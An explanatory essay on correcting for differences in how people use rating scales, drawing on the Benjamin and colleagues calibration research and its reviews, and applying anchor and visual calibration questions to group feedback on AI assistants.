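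Averaging many corrected ratings doesn't solve the problem, because the errors are lopsided. For example, the average of 74 and 93 is about 84, not 80. Asking fewer questions increases both noise and bias. Benjamin and colleagues therefore don't recommend correcting individuals' ratings, and instead estimate averages and relationships across many people.

To compare two groups, Benjamin and colleagues predict how each person would rate something at the population's average level of satisfaction, using a + b × that average. If these predictions average 3 points higher in one group, they subtract 3 points from that group's average raw rating before comparing the two. The method never divides by anyone's stretcher, so individual errors mostly cancel out. Its simplest form assumes that stretchers and satisfaction are related in the same way in both groups. They checked this assumption with a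 more flexible method and got similar results.

### The reviewers and the new data

Caspar Kaiser and Alberto Prati review the paper in The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), and both think very highly of it. Prati's main worry is the number of extra questions the correction needs. Large surveys rarely have room for more than two or three, and it is unclear how well the correction works with so few. He suspects that the need for extra questions helps to explain why surveys have not used vignettes at scale in 20 years.

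Kaiser sees a trade-off between the two main assumptions and doubts that one question can satisfy both. Everyone probably sees much the same grey circle, but people may not rate circles as they rate their lives. With a vignette about life satisfaction, people are more likely to rate it as they rate their own lives, but less likely to all understand it the same way. He also asks for comparisons with the older vignette model, and for data from other countries and from traditional surveys. He considers it good news that the life satisfaction results changed only slightly, if that holds up elsewhere.

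They may not hold up. In March 2026, Benjamin and two of his co-authors presented a revised version, which The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary* (2026) describes. It uses a nationally representative American panel of about 10,000 people, who answered three vignettes about life satisfaction and three visual questions. After a correction based on the life satisfaction vignettes, the coefficient on the logarithm of income rose from 3.65 to 5.93, so a doubling of income went with about 4 extra points of satisfaction instead of 2.5. The coefficient for unemployment changed from −5.83 to −7.21, and the one for marriage rose only from 5.21 to 5.47.

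The income result suggests that raw ratings hide part of the gap in life satisfaction between rich and poor, because poorer people rate the lives in the vignettes more generously. If people filled in details from their own lives, richer people would tend to imagine better-off characters and rate them higher, which is the opposite pattern. But poorer people may have a lower standard for a good life, and so see more satisfaction in the same description. In that case, the vignettes violate equivalence, and the correction makes the gap look too large.

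The first version of the paper, which corrected only for general habits, found no comparable change in the income result. This could mean that people's generosity in rating lives differs from their generosity in rating circles, although the sample also changed. The correlations in the height and weight checks also improved in the new data, from 0.49 to 0.60 for height and from 0.23 to 0.51 for weight.

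At the workshop, Benjamin said that people filling in details doesn't invalidate the method unless they ignore the vignette altogether. Kaiser pointed out that researchers don't know whether giving people cash or therapy changes how they use the scale. The same question arises when an AI company changes its assistant.

### Calibrating the two assistants

In the earlier example, members of group A report their satisfaction u exactly, while members of group B report 40 + 0.4u. B rates assistant X at 56 and assistant Y at 64. Suppose both groups also rate two answers, called anchors, whose true levels are 20 and 80. A rates them 20 and 80, and B rates them 48 and 72.

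A true difference of 60 points becomes a difference of 24 in B's ratings, so B's stretcher is 24/60 = 0.4. B's intercept is 48 − 0.4 × 20 = 40. The developer can now work backwards:

- X: (56 − 40) / 0.4 = 40
- Y: (64 − 40) / 0.4 = 60

These are B's true levels of satisfaction. The averages across the two groups are 55 for X and 60 for Y, so Y correctly ranks higher, and B's low satisfaction with X is visible.

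In practice, nobody knows the anchors' true levels, so the developer can instead use the average rating from both groups, which is 34 for the lower anchor and 76 for the upper one. B's rating of X is a third of the way from B's lower anchor to its upper one, so B's satisfaction with X becomes 48, which is a third of the way from 34 to 76. The same calculation gives 69 for A's satisfaction with X and 62 for both groups' satisfaction with Y. These numbers differ from the true ones, but Y still scores higher overall, the groups are still equally satisfied with Y, and B is still much less satisfied with X than A is.

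The result is less reliable if the groups see an anchor differently. Suppose the lower anchor is a weak answer that B's members, who are used to worse answers, see as a 30. They rate it 52 instead of 48. The developer still assumes that everyone sees it as a 20, and so estimates B's stretcher as 20/60, or one-third, and its intercept as about 45.3.

| B's satisfaction | With X | With Y |
|---|---|---|
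| True | 40 | 60 |
| Raw ratings | 56 | 64 |
| Corrected, both groups see the anchors alike | 40 | 60 |
| Corrected, B sees the lower anchor as 30 | 32 | 56 |

For X, the faulty correction is still closer to the truth than the raw rating, with an error of 8 points instead of 16. For Y, it is no better, since the raw ratings make B look 4 points more satisfied than A and the faulty correction makes B look 4 points less satisfied. The mistake is likely, given the evidence that poorer and less educated people are more accepting of bad health care.

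### What would happen to the contented woman's 8?

Calibration treats the poor woman's life satisfaction rating of 8 differently depending on why she gave it. Per-rater normalization would remove her high average regardless of the reason.

| Why she reports 8 | Vignettes about life satisfaction | Visual questions |
|---|---|---|
| She has adapted and feels well | Keep the 8 if she rates other lives as most people do. Lower it wrongly if she assumes that poor people in vignettes feel as she does | Keep the 8 |
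| The numbers have changed meaning | Correct the 8 if she is equally lenient about vignettes | Correct it only if she is equally lenient about circles |
| She compares herself with poorer neighbours | Lower the 8 if she judges people in vignettes against her neighbours too, even if the comparison makes her feel better | Keep the 8 |
| She has stopped wanting a clinic | Lower the 8 if she thinks nobody needs a clinic. Keep it if she assumes that other people want one | Keep the 8 |

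Visual questions are the more cautious choice. They correct for a general habit of giving high numbers and are unlikely to erase real contentment. But they will probably miss leniency that comes from hardship, since living without a clinic is unlikely to change how dark a circle looks.

Vignettes can detect that leniency, but the correction may be too large. If the woman has adapted and believes that people in her position are usually content, she will give a high rating to a vignette about someone like her. The researcher will mistake this for generous scale use and lower her score. A hedonist should object to that correction. An objective-list theorist might welcome the lower score, but the reason for it would be wrong, since neither vignettes nor calibration questions measure her health.

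### A design for AI feedback

Calibration is most useful when a developer wants to know which group an assistant serves worst. The methods come from surveys about life, health and politics, so a developer should try the following design on a small scale first.

Every rater would score a few anchor answers, mixed in random order with the ordinary ones. The anchors should range from poor to good but avoid the ends of the scale, where raters have no room to go higher or lower. An answer about eviction that omits the deadline would be a bad anchor because only some tenants would know it was missing. A recipe that stops halfway is better, since almost anyone can see what is wrong with it. The developer could also tell raters about the fault, so that they all judge with the same information.

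Raters could score an anchor by how satisfied they are with it, which brings in their own tastes, or by how satisfied a described user would be, which requires them to imagine someone else's needs. The developer could randomly assign each rater to one version. If both versions led to much the same correction, neither raters' tastes nor trouble imagining the user's needs would be likely to explain the correction.

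A few visual questions on the same slider would provide a second estimate. Suppose B appears to rate 10 points more generously than A on the anchors, but only 2 points on the circles. Either B is especially generous about AI answers, or B really sees the anchor answers as better. Interviews could help the developer decide which. The developer could also ask people to rate how quickly an answer arrived and compare their ratings with the recorded time, much as Benjamin and colleagues did with height.

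Translated labels need a separate check, such as randomly assigning bilingual raters to a language to see whether the labels alone change their scores. This wouldn't catch every problem, since bilingual people may differ from others in their group. Johnson concludes in *Approaches to Equivalence in Cross-Cultural and Cross-National Survey Research* that researchers need several methods to establish that questions are equivalent across cultures.

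The developer should then correct group averages, not individual scores, because estimates of one person's stretcher are too noisy. Benjamin and colleagues estimate the error from slips and quirks in answering at about 16 points. With just two anchors 60 points apart, that gives one person's stretcher a standard error of about 0.38. For a member of B, whose stretcher is 0.4, about one estimate in seven would be zero or negative. If 400 members of B rated X and both anchors, the group's corrected satisfaction with X would have a standard error of about 2.5 points from the same source. Working with groups also reduces the burden that worries Prati, because each rater needs to see only some of the anchors.

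Applying one correction to a whole group can still mislead when satisfaction and scale use are related within the group. If the most satisfied members of B also stretch their ratings the most, B's corrected average will be too high. The developer should check whether the results change when the group is split by characteristics such as age or education.

Having a group rate the anchors again would show whether its scale use has changed. In the earlier example of an update to X, B's members became stricter and kept rating X at 56, although their satisfaction had risen from 40 to 50. But their ratings of the anchors would fall from 48 and 72 to 44 and 68, and recalculating with the new ratings gives the correct satisfaction of 50. This works only if B's members still see the anchors the same way. If better assistants have made the weak anchor look worse to them, its lower rating partly reflects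 a real change of opinion.

Since no anchor is certain to look the same to everyone, the developer should report a range instead of a single corrected number. In comments on the paper (2026), Kaiser suggests repeating the analysis with different sets of calibration questions, and the spread of the results would help to set the range. Suppose B's members might see the lower anchor as anything from 10 to 30 and the upper one as anything from 70 to 90. B's ratings of 48, 56, 64 and 72 are evenly spaced, so:

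- B's satisfaction with X = ⅔ × lower anchor + ⅓ × upper anchor, which is between 30 and 50
- B's satisfaction with Y = ⅓ × lower anchor + ⅔ × upper anchor, which is between 50 and 70

A's satisfaction with X is 70, which is above B's whole range, so B is less satisfied with X than A is. B is 13 to 27 points more satisfied with Y than with X, while A is 10 points less satisfied, so Y has the higher average across the whole range. But A's satisfaction with Y is 60, in the middle of B's range for Y, so the developer can't tell which group is more satisfied with Y.
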